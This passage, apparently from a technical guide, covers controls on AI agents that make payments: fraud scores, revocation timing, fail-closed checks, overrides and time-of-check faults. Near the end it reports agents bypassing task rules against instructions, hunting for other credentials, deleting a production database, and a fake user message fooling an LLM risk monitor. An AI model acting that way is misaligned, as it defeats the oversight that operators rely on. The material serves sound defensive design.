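Their results also show why a detection rate can't be interpreted without a false-alarm rate. The same detectors caught 26% of attacks when allowed to flag 1% of harmless traffic, and 69% when allowed to flag 20%. A company comparing fraud products should ask for both figures at the same setting.

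Users can commit fraud too, by falsely claiming that an agent acted without permission. Srivastava and Paul expect this to become the main risk wherever users can reverse payments. Signed mandates could help counter such claims. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how the parties can combine mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user approved, but it leaves the dispute process to others.

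### Scores that drift or have no clear scale

A fraud score can lose accuracy without any change to the software. Suppose more customers start using agents, and the detector in the earlier example begins to flag 3% of honest payments instead of 1%. It would then flag 3,077 payments, of which only 2.6% are fraudulent. Step-up would now cost more than it saves on a $100 payment, and for a $12,000 payment it would become slightly cheaper than blocking.

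To notice this, the company has to compare scores with outcomes. Of the payments the detector gave a 5% chance of fraud, about 5% should turn out to be fraudulent. But reports of fraud may arrive weeks later, and the company may never learn whether a blocked payment was legitimate. It can investigate a random sample of blocked payments by hand, or allow a few small ones through and accept the occasional loss.

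Criminals can also cause drift deliberately. Srivastava and Paul warn that a patient seller can shift the history a detector uses to learn what is normal, for instance by raising prices slowly. They suggest comparing prices with the seller's public listing, because the seller can't change the listing without changing the price for everyone.

Scores from outside vendors are harder to check. OpenAI's specification defines a risk signal by its type, an integer score and the action taken. Its example has the type "card_testing" (criminals trying stolen cards with small purchases) and a score of 10, but the specification gives no scale, so a merchant cannot tell whether 10 is high or low. Before using such a score to block payments, the company should find out how often past payments with each score proved fraudulent, and check again whenever the vendor changes its model. Until it has done this,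 staff can use the score to decide which payments to review first.

Ogunsusi's system also shows which facts contributed most to each score. This helps a reviewer spot an obviously poor reason, but it does not show that the score is correct.

### Sanctions matches

Sanctions laws prohibit payments to listed people and organisations, so the cost formula does not apply. A confirmed match should block a $1 payment as well as a $12,000 one, even if the fraud score is low.

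Matching can still be uncertain, because different people share names and the same name can have several spellings. Screening software may therefore return a similarity score, which the company can use to select cases for a trained reviewer. The payment must wait for the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer rules out a match, the record should identify the party and the version of the sanctions list, so that the same false match does not stop every later payment. The company must check again when the list is updated.

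### Appeals against wrong blocks

The 999 honest payments flagged in the earlier example may not be spread evenly among customers. A detector that treats night-time purchases as suspicious could repeatedly block someone who works night shifts. A merchant that trusts only agents on a registry could turn away customers whose agents come from small developers. The company should compare how often it wrongly flags different groups, since the rate can be high for one group even when the overall rate is low.

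A blocked customer needs a way to reach someone who can release the payment. The company should tell the customer that a check stopped the payment, although the law may limit what it can disclose about a sanctions match or a suspected crime. The reviewer should look for new evidence, such as confirmation from the payee, because rerunning the same score will probably give the same result. An agent may submit the appeal, but it must not be able to decide the appeal or get around the block by splitting the payment. If the appeal succeeds, the company should correct whatever data caused the block and record the payment as legitimate, so that the detector does not repeat the mistake. The company should review appeals faster when a delay would cause more harm. A tenant whose rent is due may need an answer the same day, while a supplier's invoice due next month can wait.

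## Setting how old a state reading may be

All of these checks rely on readings that were true at an earlier moment. If the policy engine reads the supplier register at 10:04 for a payment that the gateway sends at 10:07, it misses the hold that the finance team placed at 10:05. The company therefore needs a maximum age for each state, which is how long the engine may rely on a reading after the moment it was true at its source.

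### Adding up the delays

A reading's age is counted from when the fact was last known to be true at its source, not from when the gateway fetched it. If the company exports its supplier register at 02:00 and the engine reads the export at 10:07, the reading is more than eight hours old. A log that shows only the fetch time would make it look fresh. Age is also different from the time since the record last changed. If the register confirmed a supplier's record one second ago, the reading is one second old, even if the record has stayed the same for two years.

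Several delays can cause an agent to keep acting on an old state after the source changes. As an illustration, suppose the company revokes the delegation of an agent that sends two payments a second.

| Delay | Cause | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Source lag | The identity system publishes changes every 30 seconds | 30 |
| Propagation | The change travels to the gateway's region | 5 |
| Cache age | The gateway reuses each reading for up to a minute | 60 |
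| Decision to effect | The payment waits in a queue and the bank commits it | 10 |

In the worst case, the old authority keeps working for

30 + 5 + 60 + 10 = 105 seconds

and the agent sends 105 × 2 = 210 payments without authority. If the revocation is equally likely to fall at any point in the publishing and caching cycles, those two delays average half their maximum, and the expected figures are 60 seconds and 120 payments.

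The sum also shows that the cache is the delay most worth reducing. Removing it would lower the worst case to 90 payments, while a faster network could save at most ten payments. Caches are easy to miss because different teams may run them. If the identity system's replies passed through another 60-second cache, the total would be 165 seconds, but each team would know only about its own cache. A shorter maximum age can't remove the last ten seconds, because they pass after the engine has read the state.

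### Limits on time and limits on use

The number of unauthorised actions depends on the agent's speed as well as the delay. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), a March preprint by an author at the identity-security company Okta, compares four ways of ending an agent's authority. Its model is borrowed from computer processors, which keep their own copies of shared memory and must detect when another processor has changed it. A token is similarly a copy of a permission.

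In the formulas below, *v* is the number of operations the agent performs per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The last column gives the result for one agent that performed 100 operations per tick and lost its authority at the start.

| Strategy | How it works | Most unauthorised operations | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The credential works until it expires, here after 60 ticks | *v* × lifetime | 6,000 |
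| Lazy checking | The system rechecks the credential at intervals, here every 23 ticks | *v* × (network delay + check interval) | 2,400 |
| Eager invalidation | The issuer immediately notifies everyone who holds the credential, here with a delay of 5 ticks | *v* × network delay | 500 |
| Use limit | The credential works for *n* operations, here 50 | *n* | 50 |

Under a use limit, the agent has to ask the issuer for a new credential after *n* operations. The issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent's authority in the meantime. An agent that has already used *k* of its *n* operations at revocation can perform only *n* − *k* more. A faster agent uses these up sooner but gets no more of them. At 1,000 operations a tick, the lease would allow 60,000 unauthorised operations, while the use limit would still allow only 50.

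The results confirm that the program follows the formulas, but they provide little evidence about real systems. All ten runs gave identical numbers because the agent's schedule was fixed. The match is also less exact than Parakhin reports. His prediction for lazy checking assumes a network delay of one tick, but the stated delay for this scenario is five, which would make the prediction 2,800.

The advantage of a use limit also depends on the agent being fast. In a second scenario, with ten slower agents in a chain of delegations, the use limit allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations, compared with 29.9 for a lease and 14.9 for eager invalidation. A slow agent may hold a credential for a long time before using it up, so a use limit needs an expiry time as well. The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten credentials of 50 uses each could perform 500 operations.

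A lower limit requires more frequent renewals. Parakhin estimates that 2% of operations need a renewal with a limit of 50, and 10% with a limit of ten. A limit of 50 may be reasonable for updating customer records, but 50 payments of $12,000 come to $600,000, and a single deletion can destroy a database. Parakhin acknowledges that the limit restricts the number of operations but not their harm, because an attacker could choose the most damaging ones. For an action that does irreversible harm, the only adequate limit is one, which means checking every action.

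### Calculating a maximum age

A maximum age should depend on how often the state turns adverse, how much the action puts at risk and how much a fresh reading costs. Let *λ* be the rate of adverse changes, *L* the loss from acting after one, *c* the cost of a fresh reading and *a* the age of the existing reading. Over a short period, the chance that the state has turned adverse since the reading is about *λa*. A fresh reading is worth its cost when

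*λaL* > *c*, which rearranges to *a* > *c* / (*λL*)

The same source can need very different age limits for different actions. If a typical supplier goes on hold once a year, the company would lose the whole payment, and a fresh reading costs a tenth of a cent, then the maximum age for a $12,000 payment is about 2.6 seconds. For a $50 refund with the same rate and cost, it is about ten and a half minutes.

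This calculation treats each action separately. When many actions share one cached reading, such as the agent's own revocation status, a refresh costs less per action but an outdated reading does more harm. If the agent performs *v* actions a second and the gateway refreshes the reading every *T* seconds, the combined cost per second is

*c* / *T* + *λvLT* / 2

The division by two appears because a change falls, on average, halfway between refreshes. The total is lowest when

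*T* = √(2*c* / (*λvL*))

For an agent that issues two $50 refunds a second and loses its authority once a year, this gives about 25 seconds. That is much less than ten and a half minutes, because a single revocation would make every refund in the interval wrong.

The least reliable input is usually *λ*, the rate of adverse changes, because these changes are not spread evenly over the year. A supplier whose bank details changed this morning is far more likely to go on hold today than on an average day. If it is 100 times more likely, the 2.6-second limit falls to 0.026 seconds, and in practice the company must read the register for every such payment. The company should therefore estimate the rate separately for risky payments instead of averaging it over all suppliers.

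### Maximum ages for the $12,000 payment

*Provable Authority*, ChainIT's proposal for its own product, also rejects a single age limit for all facts. Each fact has its own maximum age, which depends on the source, the kind of evidence, the risk of the transaction and several other factors. The system counts the age of a revocation status from when the issuer published it, and the age of other evidence, such as a sanctions result, from when that evidence took effect. Both must be within their limits, because a fresh revocation status does not make an old sanctions result current. However, if the issuer built its status list from data that was already 30 seconds old, counting from publication misses those 30 seconds.

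The protocol sorts transactions into three risk tiers. A small, reversible payment to a known payee can use a published status within the longest approved limit. An ordinary supplier payment needs a more recent one. A payment that is large, irreversible or going to a changed destination needs a live query. The $12,000 payment belongs in the last tier. The paper does not give the limits in seconds, so a company must choose its own. A reasonable set for this payment might be:

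| State | Maximum age at the decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the agent, delegation or approval | 2 seconds | One revocation can affect every payment the agent makes |
| Payments incident | 30 seconds | Engineers take minutes to declare an incident, so faster readings would gain little |
| Supplier hold | 2 seconds | The calculation gave 2.6 seconds, and the register is easy to query |
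| Fraud risk | 60 seconds, and newer than the last change to the supplier's bank details | A score from before the change says nothing about the new account |

The two-second limits in effect require a live query, with time for the reply and the decision. The limit for incidents is looser because the earlier ledger fault had already let 360 payments through before anyone declared it. At that agent's rate of 30 payments a minute, relying on a 30-second-old reading would let through at most 15 more. The table omits the remaining budget because the ledger reserves the money as it checks the balance.

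The engine should test each reading against its own limit. An average would let three fresh readings hide an old one.

### Readings in the wrong order

The fraud score has a second condition because a recent reading can still predate a change that matters. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google dealt with this problem in the permission system behind Calendar, Drive and YouTube. In one example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material. Bob should not see the new material, but he will if a server checks his request against a copy of the list from before his removal. That copy may be only a second old, so a maximum age of two seconds would not prevent the error.

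In their other example, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, and Charlie then moves documents into the folder. The documents inherit that list, so a server that applied the move but not the removal would show them to Bob.

Zanzibar prevents both errors by keeping changes in order. For new content, it also uses a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie.

1. When Charlie saves the new material, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions.
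2. Zanzibar returns a token that contains a timestamp later than every earlier permission change.
3. The application saves the token and the new material together.
4. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the token with its request. Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the token.

If *T*ᵣ is the time of Bob's removal, *T*ₙ the time in the token and *T* the time of the permissions that Zanzibar uses to check Bob, then

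*T*ᵣ < *T*ₙ ≤ *T*

so the check always includes the removal.

The method is practical because few checks need the newest data. Pang and colleagues report that requests with tokens more than ten seconds old, which a nearby copy of the data can usually answer, were about 100 times as common as requests with newer tokens, which often required a trip to another region. Companies outside Google can use a similar method through SpiceDB, AuthZed's permissions database, which has its own version of these tokens.

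A token sets the oldest version a check may use but does not limit the reading's age, so the payment company needs the maximum age as well. Suppose the company stored such tokens with its invoices. If a clerk entered an invoice at 10:06, its token would require any later payment of that invoice to use a version of the register that included the 10:05 hold. The token on an invoice from 10:00 would guarantee only the state at 10:00, so a payment at 10:07 could still miss the hold.

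Zanzibar also evaluates all parts of a check as they stood at a single moment, which an engine that queries several separate systems usually can't do. Suppose the finance team moves a supplier from the hold list to a list of permanently blocked suppliers. If the engine reads the blocked list just before the move and the hold list just after it, it finds the supplier on neither, even though both readings are less than a second old. To prevent this, the team must add the supplier to the blocked list before removing it from the hold list, and the engine must query the hold list first and the blocked list second, without using cached copies. Then, if the supplier has already left the hold list when the engine reads it, the engine will find the supplier on the blocked list.

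### Published propagation times

Large cloud providers publish estimates of how long their permission changes take, and most are much longer than two seconds. The payment counts are again based on an agent that sends two payments a second.

- Policy changes at Google: Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical time of 2 minutes, but potentially 7 minutes or longer. The agent could send 240 payments in 2 minutes and 840 in 7.
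- Group membership at Google: according to Google Cloud, these changes take from several minutes to potentially hours, and removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. The slower direction is the one that matters for revocation.
- Urgent account events at Microsoft: Microsoft aims to respond almost immediately when, for example, an administrator disables an account, but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, or 1,800 payments.
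- Policy and group changes at Microsoft: these can take up to a day, or 172,800 payments. Microsoft has cut the delay to two hours for some policy updates.

These figures concern access to the providers' own services, such as email and files at Microsoft, not to a bank. They still show that how a company withdraws access can matter more than how quickly its staff react. When a group change must apply immediately, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's session as well.

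Microsoft's faster mechanism, continuous access evaluation, sends urgent events to the services that accept its tokens. This allows the tokens to last up to 28 hours instead of the default of one hour. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365*, a September 2026 guide from Office 365 for IT Pros, cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If an event is lost, the old access could remain in place for more than a day, instead of an hour at most.

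Agents may get less protection than people do. For software that runs under its own identity, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits the mechanism to requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its cloud data. It excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles for the developer. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* gives a 24-hour token lifetime for the software identities that the mechanism covers. A company should therefore check what kind of identity its agent uses and which services the agent calls before relying on the mechanism.

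Permission changes can also take longer than the typical time to spread. Google Cloud lists an incident on 5 June 2022, lasting 3 hours and 57 minutes, in which changes to policies and group memberships spread more slowly than usual. A company that needs to stop payments within seconds should therefore rely on its own stop switch and treat the cloud provider's permissions as a second barrier.

### Clock error

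To calculate a reading's age, the gateway subtracts the source's timestamp from its own time. If the gateway's clock is three seconds slow, every reading looks three seconds younger than it is. When each clock may be wrong by up to *ε*, the true age could be as high as

measured age + 2*ε*

and the engine should compare this sum with the limit. With clocks accurate to half a second, a two-second limit leaves only one second for the measured age. A reading whose timestamp lies in the future is a sign that a clock is wrong, so the engine should not treat it as perfectly fresh.

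For a direct query, the gateway can avoid comparing clocks. It records the time on its own clock when it sends the query and again when the engine decides. If the source looks up its authoritative record after the query arrives, the reading cannot be older than the time between those two moments. This limit does not hold if the source answers from a cache.

Ordering changes is harder because they happen in many places. Zanzibar relies on TrueTime, the clock service of Google's Spanner database, to give related changes timestamps in the right order. Pang and colleagues explain that if a check needs data as of a time that has not yet arrived, the database waits until TrueTime has passed it. A company without such a service can have a single system number each change, which shows the order of changes but not their age.

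### Detecting excess age

An outdated source often appears to be working normally. For example, a copy of the supplier register that has stopped receiving updates still answers quickly and without errors. Monitoring that tracks only response times and failures will miss the problem, so the gateway should also measure the age of every reading at each decision.

On a graph, the age of a cached reading normally rises until the gateway refreshes it and then drops. With a 60-second cache and 35 seconds of earlier delay, the age should move between 35 and 95 seconds. If it keeps rising past 95, a refresh has failed. The company should watch the highest ages as well as the average, because the average can stay low even when some readings are badly outdated. If 100 of 10,000 payments rely on readings that are ten minutes old and the rest on readings that are one second old, the average age is only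 about seven seconds.

A copy that shows no recent changes may be current or out of date, and a lack of revocation events is ambiguous in the same way. Zanzibar's change feed regularly includes a marker that shows how up to date the receiver is, even when nothing has changed. The payment company could do the same by having the register update a dummy record every second. The age of that record in the gateway's copy would then show how far behind the copy is.

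Some delays leave no timestamp, such as the time the register takes to publish a hold after someone enters it. The company can measure the total delay by placing a test supplier on hold and timing how long the gateway keeps accepting very small payments to it. Staff should repeat the test at busy times, when queues are longest, and after any change to a cache. If the gateway accepts payments for 40 seconds and the limit for holds is two seconds, it is probably reading a copy whose delay nobody included in the total.

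## Deciding when a state source is missing or contradictory

If a policy engine checks the supplier register for a hold and gets no usable answer, it must treat the result as "unknown", separate from "clear" and "on hold". Software easily turns "unknown" into "clear" by accident. For example, if a program hits a connection error when requesting a supplier's holds and carries on with an empty list, the supplier appears to have no holds.

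The mandatory gates in *Trust Is Not a Score* can return unknown as well as pass or fail, and an unknown result also blocks the action. With the values in the order fail < unknown < pass, the combined result is the lowest one:

result = min(G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ)

If the register shows a hold, the engine can therefore deny the payment without waiting for a fraud service that has stopped responding.

### Kinds of unknown

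- Timeout: the source did not answer in time. Repeating a query is harmless, but a request to reserve money may have succeeded before the reply got lost. The engine should repeat that request with the same reference number, so that the ledger does not reserve the money twice.
- Error: the source replied that it could not answer. A busy source may recover in seconds, but one that rejects the engine's credentials will keep doing so until someone fixes them.
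- No record: the source works but has no entry for the supplier. In a complete list of held suppliers, a missing entry means that there is no hold. In a register of approved suppliers, it means that nobody has approved this one.
- Expired reading: the last reading is past its maximum age. An old "on hold" is still a good reason to wait, but an old "clear" is not a good reason to pay.
- Disagreement: two sources give different answers, so at least one is wrong or out of date.
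- Failed signature: the engine can't confirm who sent the answer or whether someone altered it. The cause may be a forgery or a key that the source changed without notice. The engine should ignore the content and alert the security team.

An engine that blocks an action when it cannot complete a required check fails closed. One that permits the action fails open.

### What browsers did when nobody answered

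For years, web browsers failed open when they couldn't check whether a website's certificate had been revoked. A browser uses the certificate to verify the site, and the issuer can revoke it, for instance after the site's secret key is stolen. Browsers checked for revocation by querying the issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, all of them accepted the certificate by default if the query failed.

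Browser makers had practical reasons for not requiring an answer from the certificate issuer. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer, gives the example of public wireless networks that have a secure login page and block all other traffic until the user logs in. A browser that required an answer from the issuer could not have shown the login page. According to a comment in Mozilla's *Bug 1849744*, about 10% of OCSP checks fail because of network errors.

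The revocation check was weak because an attacker who can intercept someone's connection to a website can usually block the query too. ImperialViolet compares it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

How far this argument applies to payments depends on how often the source fails by accident. Let *q* be the share of payments in which an attacker silences the source, and *u* the share of the others in which it fails by accident. The chance that a silence is an attack is

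*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*u*)

A missing response is stronger evidence of an attack when the source rarely fails. Suppose that *q* is one in 10,000. If the supplier register fails for 0.1% of payments, a missing response has a 9% chance of being an attack, far above the 0.33% at which blocking a $12,000 payment became cheaper than allowing it. If the register failed as often as OCSP, the chance would be only 0.1%.

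### What replaced the live query

Chrome responded by sending browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of only during the attack. The list was selective, and Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that recent versions cover about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%.

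CRLite is Firefox's replacement for OCSP, the live revocation query. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has kept a compact local copy of all revocations of publicly logged certificates, updated it every 12 hours and checked it at each new connection. Mozilla planned to turn off OCSP in version 142 for domain-validated certificates, for which the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the web address. Issuers no longer have to support OCSP, and Ristić (2025) reported in *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* that Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, would drop it in May 2025.

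Using the local copy avoids a network failure at the moment of use, and the software can measure the copy's age. A payment company could do the same for facts that change slowly, but a copy up to 12 hours old would be useless for a supplier hold with a two-second age limit.

The changeover also produced a gap. Mozilla (2018) presented a plan in which Firefox would fall back to OCSP when its local data was old. But a commenter on Mozilla's *Bug 1429800* reported that Firefox was accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates because Let's Encrypt no longer offered OCSP for new certificates. Before retiring a state source, a company should find every rule that reads it and confirm that those rules block the action when the source is gone.

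Mozilla's *CA/History of Revocation Checking* describes a stricter option for browsers called Must-Staple, which let a website's owner make browsers refuse the connection unless the site itself supplied a current revocation status. The owner made the choice, knowing how much was at stake. Similarly, the finance team could mark certain suppliers as payable only with a live reading, whatever the general rule is.

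### When blocking does the damage

On 12 June 2025 a fault in a policy check disrupted Google's cloud services worldwide. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), someone added a policy containing unintended blank fields, and the system copied it to every region within seconds. The program that checks requests against policies and quotas crashed when it read the blanks, so valid requests failed. The outage also disrupted Ventrata's web checkout and payment processing.

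Google said it would redesign the program to fail open, so that a broken check no longer stops requests. Failing open is sensible for a quota, where the likely result is that some customers exceed their allowance for a while, but it would be a poor rule for revocation. The blank fields also show that an engine must treat a missing value as "unknown" in its own policies as well as in its sources.

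Before Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, accepts a change, it can send the request to a webhook, a separate program that checks or modifies requests. Operators choose whether Kubernetes rejects the change when the webhook fails (the setting Fail) or lets it through (Ignore). Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives Fail as the default, but recommends Ignore for webhooks that modify requests, with a separate check of the final result. For example, if a webhook that adds a missing label is down, a request that already has the label can still go through, and the later check rejects one that lacks it.

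Failing closed can also block repairs to the failed check. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes an incident that began while Jetstack was upgrading a group of machines used by many teams. According to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a webhook set to Fail had become unavailable, and Kubernetes then rejected the changes needed to restart it. SysEleven's *Implications of custom WebhookConfigurations* adds that requests waiting for a failed webhook can clog the server and make unrelated requests fail.

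The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to exempt a webhook's own namespace from its checks and to set short timeouts. The payment company needs similar exemptions so that an agent can restart the supplier register without first getting a reading from it.

### Testing the ban on failing open

Errico's specification, AARM, states that a compliant system must not have a fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation, but it is less strict elsewhere. For designs in which the controls run inside the agent's own software, it describes the failure mode as configurable and only recommends failing closed. For vendor-hosted agents, it requires that customers be able to choose failing closed, which implies that they could choose otherwise.

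The security company Gen Digital takes the opposite position in its specification, AARTS. If the checking engine crashes or times out, the agent's software treats the result as "allow" and logs the failure. Gen Digital considers this the right default for developer tools, where delays matter, but expects large companies to reconsider it. The default should depend on the action rather than the type of tool, because developer tools can also do serious damage, as when Replit's agent deleted a production database.

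The ban makes sense when the whole engine is down, because nothing is checking revocation or the stop switch. It is harder to defend when only one minor state is missing. For example, an agent might be about to add an internal note to an invoice when the engine can't determine whether the invoice is in dispute. Blocking the note protects nobody, since a person can delete it later.

The company can permit the note without breaking the ban by writing a rule that does not require the dispute status for internal notes. The engine still evaluates the policy and checks the agent's authority. But if the rule refers to the dispute status and the field is empty, AARM requires the engine to defer the action and deny it when the deferral times out. The company therefore has to add the exception to the policy before the outage.

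Nobody has yet shown how much delay, queueing or denied service failing closed causes in practice, and *Trust Is Not a Score* acknowledges that its synthetic tests did not measure these effects. The tests also show that failing closed cannot stop a problem that no check reports. When a language model from another vendor wrote 79 faulty code changes without seeing the gates, the gates passed 35. The author excluded 17 of the 79 because they were outside what the gates were meant to catch or resulted from faults in the test setup, and counted 16 misses among the remaining 62.

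### The availability cost

If an action needs *n* independent sources, each available for a share *A* of the time, all of them are available for a share *A*ⁿ. With five sources at 99.9%, the share of actions that fail-closed rules would block is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

or about 44 hours a year of continuous operation. An agent that sends 30 payments a minute would have about 79,000 payments blocked. The engine may see worse availability than the source's operator reports, because an answer that arrives after the timeout is no use to it.

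If all five sources ran on one database and failed only when it did, they would be unavailable for about 9 hours a year instead of 44. But shared failures make backups less useful. Suppose each source has a backup that is available 99.9% of the time. If a source and its backup fail independently, they are rarely down together, and the blocked time falls to under three minutes a year. If one failure in ten takes out both, the blocked time rises to more than four hours.

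Downtime also tends to come in long outages rather than being spread evenly. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a cooling failure at one European site in July interrupted three services for 14 hours and 55 minutes, more than a source with 99.9% availability should lose in a year. In the June 2025 outage, Google's public status page also went down, and the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. An incident source hosted on the systems it reports on will often provide no information during the most important incidents.

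### Responses between allowing and blocking

The table gives one reasonable set of responses for states such as holds, disputes and limits, but it does not cover revocation or the stop switch. If the engine can't confirm that the agent still has authority, it should block the action in every column.

| Kind of unknown | Reversible, such as flagging an invoice | Compensable, such as a $50 refund | Irreversible, such as a $12,000 payment |
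|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or error | Retry once, then allow and recheck later | Use a second source, or allow under a lower limit | Use a second source, or defer |
| No record, and no rule for what that means | Allow, and report the gap | Ask a person | Deny until someone adds the record |
| Expired reading that was clear | Allow and recheck later | Allow under a lower limit | Defer until there is a fresh reading |
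| Disagreement | Apply the more restrictive answer | Apply the more restrictive answer, and query both again | Apply the more restrictive answer, and ask whoever owns the fact |
| Failed signature | Use a second source | Defer | Deny |

A second source must hold the same information as the first and be just as current. Last night's export of the supplier register is available when the register is down, but it doesn't include a hold placed this morning. For a large payment, the best second source may be a phone call to the finance team.

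A reduced limit has to apply to the total refunded during the outage, because an agent could otherwise send any number of small refunds. If the company is prepared to risk $500, the gateway counts refunds against that sum and stops allowing them when it is used up. If the shared ledger is down, five gateways cannot keep a common count, so each should get a limit of $100.

### Asking a person

Sending unknown cases to a person works only if someone is available to decide. *Trust Is Not a Score* requires a policy to name the responsible reviewer, the owner of the safe fallback, a deadline and how large a queue reviewers can handle. If no qualified reviewer can respond in time, the system defers or stops the action and never approves it automatically. A version that assumed reviewers were always available chose the wrong response in two of the paper's 18 hand-written scenarios.

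The size of the queue follows from the other figures. If *r* reviewers each need *m* minutes per case and every case has a deadline of *D* minutes, they can accept

*rD* / *m*

cases at once. Three reviewers who need two minutes each can clear 90 cases within an hour. An outage that holds 30 payments a minute would fill that queue in just over three minutes. The company should therefore reserve review for the payments where a delay would be most costly, and defer the rest immediately.

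Reviewers also need information that the engine lacks. If the register is down for the engine, it is probably down for them too, and a reviewer who sees only "hold status unknown" can do little more than guess. The request should specify which fact is missing and whom to call.

### When two sources disagree

When two sources disagree, the agent follows the more restrictive one, unless the company has named a source that outranks the other for that fact. If the register shows a hold and the payment system's copy doesn't, the agent defers the payment. If the register shows that finance has lifted the hold but the copy still shows it, the payment can proceed, because finance makes that decision in the register. If the register gives no status, a copy that shows a hold is enough to defer the payment, but a copy that shows no hold leaves the status unknown.

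The ranking of sources has to depend on the fact being checked. For example, the supplier's bank outranks the company on whether an account is open, but not on whether the company has placed a hold. Majority votes are unreliable because three systems that load the same nightly export will repeat any mistake in it.

Many disagreements between sources arise because one has older data than another. In the discussion of Mozilla's *Bug 1849744*, users found that CRLite accepted a revoked certificate that OCSP rejected, and the difference disappeared after CRLite updated. The restrictive answer was right in that case, but following the most restrictive source also stops some sound payments. If five sources each wrongly flag 1% of sound payments, independently of one another, 4.9% of sound payments will stop. Anyone who can write to the least protected source can also stop payments deliberately.

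Policies can conflict as well as facts. When two policies of equal priority give different decisions, Errico requires the system to defer the action. The company should then correct the policies, or the next similar payment will trigger the same conflict.

### Emergency overrides

A long outage will eventually create pressure to proceed without the missing state. Google was partly prepared for this in its 2025 outage because it had a "red-button" that could switch off the faulty policy path. Its engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, but they didn't finish deploying the switch everywhere until about 40 minutes after the incident began. A company that had to design an override during the outage would probably take longer.

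An override should replace one missing reading and leave the other checks running. Suppose the register is down and 20 suppliers need payment today. A finance manager phones colleagues to confirm that none of the 20 is on hold, then signs a statement saying so, which expires at 17:00. The engine uses the statement in place of the register but still checks revocation, the budget and fraud risk. When the register returns, the company checks every payment made under the override against it.

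The override must also work during the failure it is meant for. An override that requires the manager to log in through the identity system is useless when that system is down.

Overrides are open to abuse because they are a known way past a check. A thief could cause an outage and then phone the finance team with an urgent request, and staff may start using the override as a shortcut. Requiring a second approver helps, as does counting how often each person uses the override. If a team needs it every month, either the source is too unreliable or the check should not be mandatory.

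The agent must not be able to invoke the override, and text that claims an emergency must not be treated as an emergency. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a test of a system in which a language model scored the danger of each tool call out of 10 and sent any call that scored 3 or above to a person. A harmful action's average score fell from 8.1 to 3.7 when the testers added a fake message from the user, and in 12 of the 30 runs with that message, the action scored too low to reach a person.

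### Agents that try again

A clerk whose payment is refused usually asks why. An agent may simply try again, and this can turn a rare lapse into a likely one. Suppose a supplier is on hold, but the gateway fails open whenever the register times out, which happens on 0.1% of attempts. If an agent repeats the refused payment 1,000 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

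This takes about 33 minutes at one attempt every two seconds. The gateway can prevent this by storing the hold so that a later timeout does not erase it.

A retry limit also helps. *Trust Is Not a Score* gives each proposed action a fixed number of retries, and switching to another component counts toward the limit. When no retries remain, the system can only escalate, defer or stop. The limit should apply to the intended effect, such as paying a particular invoice, because an agent could otherwise reset the count by changing the wording or splitting the amount.

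When blocked, some agents look for another way to act. Errico describes how an agent that gets a permission error may search for other credentials instead of reporting the problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* describes a reported case in which an agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent's software then stored the bypass as a reusable skill, and later rounds of automatic refinement improved it. If a connector holds the only credentials that can make payments, an agent that bypasses the gateway cannot make a payment.

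When the gateway refuses a request, it should tell the agent that the payment is waiting, that repeating the request will not help, and when the agent may ask again. A bare "failed" may lead the agent to experiment, while "the register is down, and refunds under $50 still work" shows it how to get around the check. The gateway should send the details to the person responsible for the payment. Waiting times should vary at random, because hundreds of agents returning at the same moment can overload a source that has just recovered. In Google's outage, restarting tasks overloaded a database in this way, and one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

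## Keeping the check valid until the action takes effect

A company can query the right source, get a fresh answer and still pay a supplier on hold, because the answer can change before the bank moves the money. Suppose the $12,000 payment goes through every check described so far, with this timing:

- 10:04:58: the policy engine queries the supplier register and finds no hold.
- 10:04:59: the engine permits the payment.
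- 10:05:00: the finance team places the hold.
- 10:05:01: the gateway dispatches the payment.
- 10:05:09: the bank commits the transfer.

The reading was one second old when the engine relied on it, within the two-second limit. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on it after it has stopped being true. In the example, a hold that arrives in the 11 seconds between 10:04:58 and 10:05:09 misses the check, even though the money has not yet moved.

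Programmers have long known this fault from operating systems. A privileged program checks that a user may write to a file with a certain name, an attacker then makes the name point to a different file, and the program writes to that file. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard remedies. The program can open the file before the check and never look up the name again, or the operating system can check and write in a single operation.

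Both remedies apply to payments. An approval to "pay the supplier" leaves the bank account to be looked up later, so a thief who edits the supplier's record can redirect the money without touching the approval. Naming the account number in the approval prevents this. Checking and paying in a single operation is harder, because the register and the bank are separate systems.

### Tests on agents

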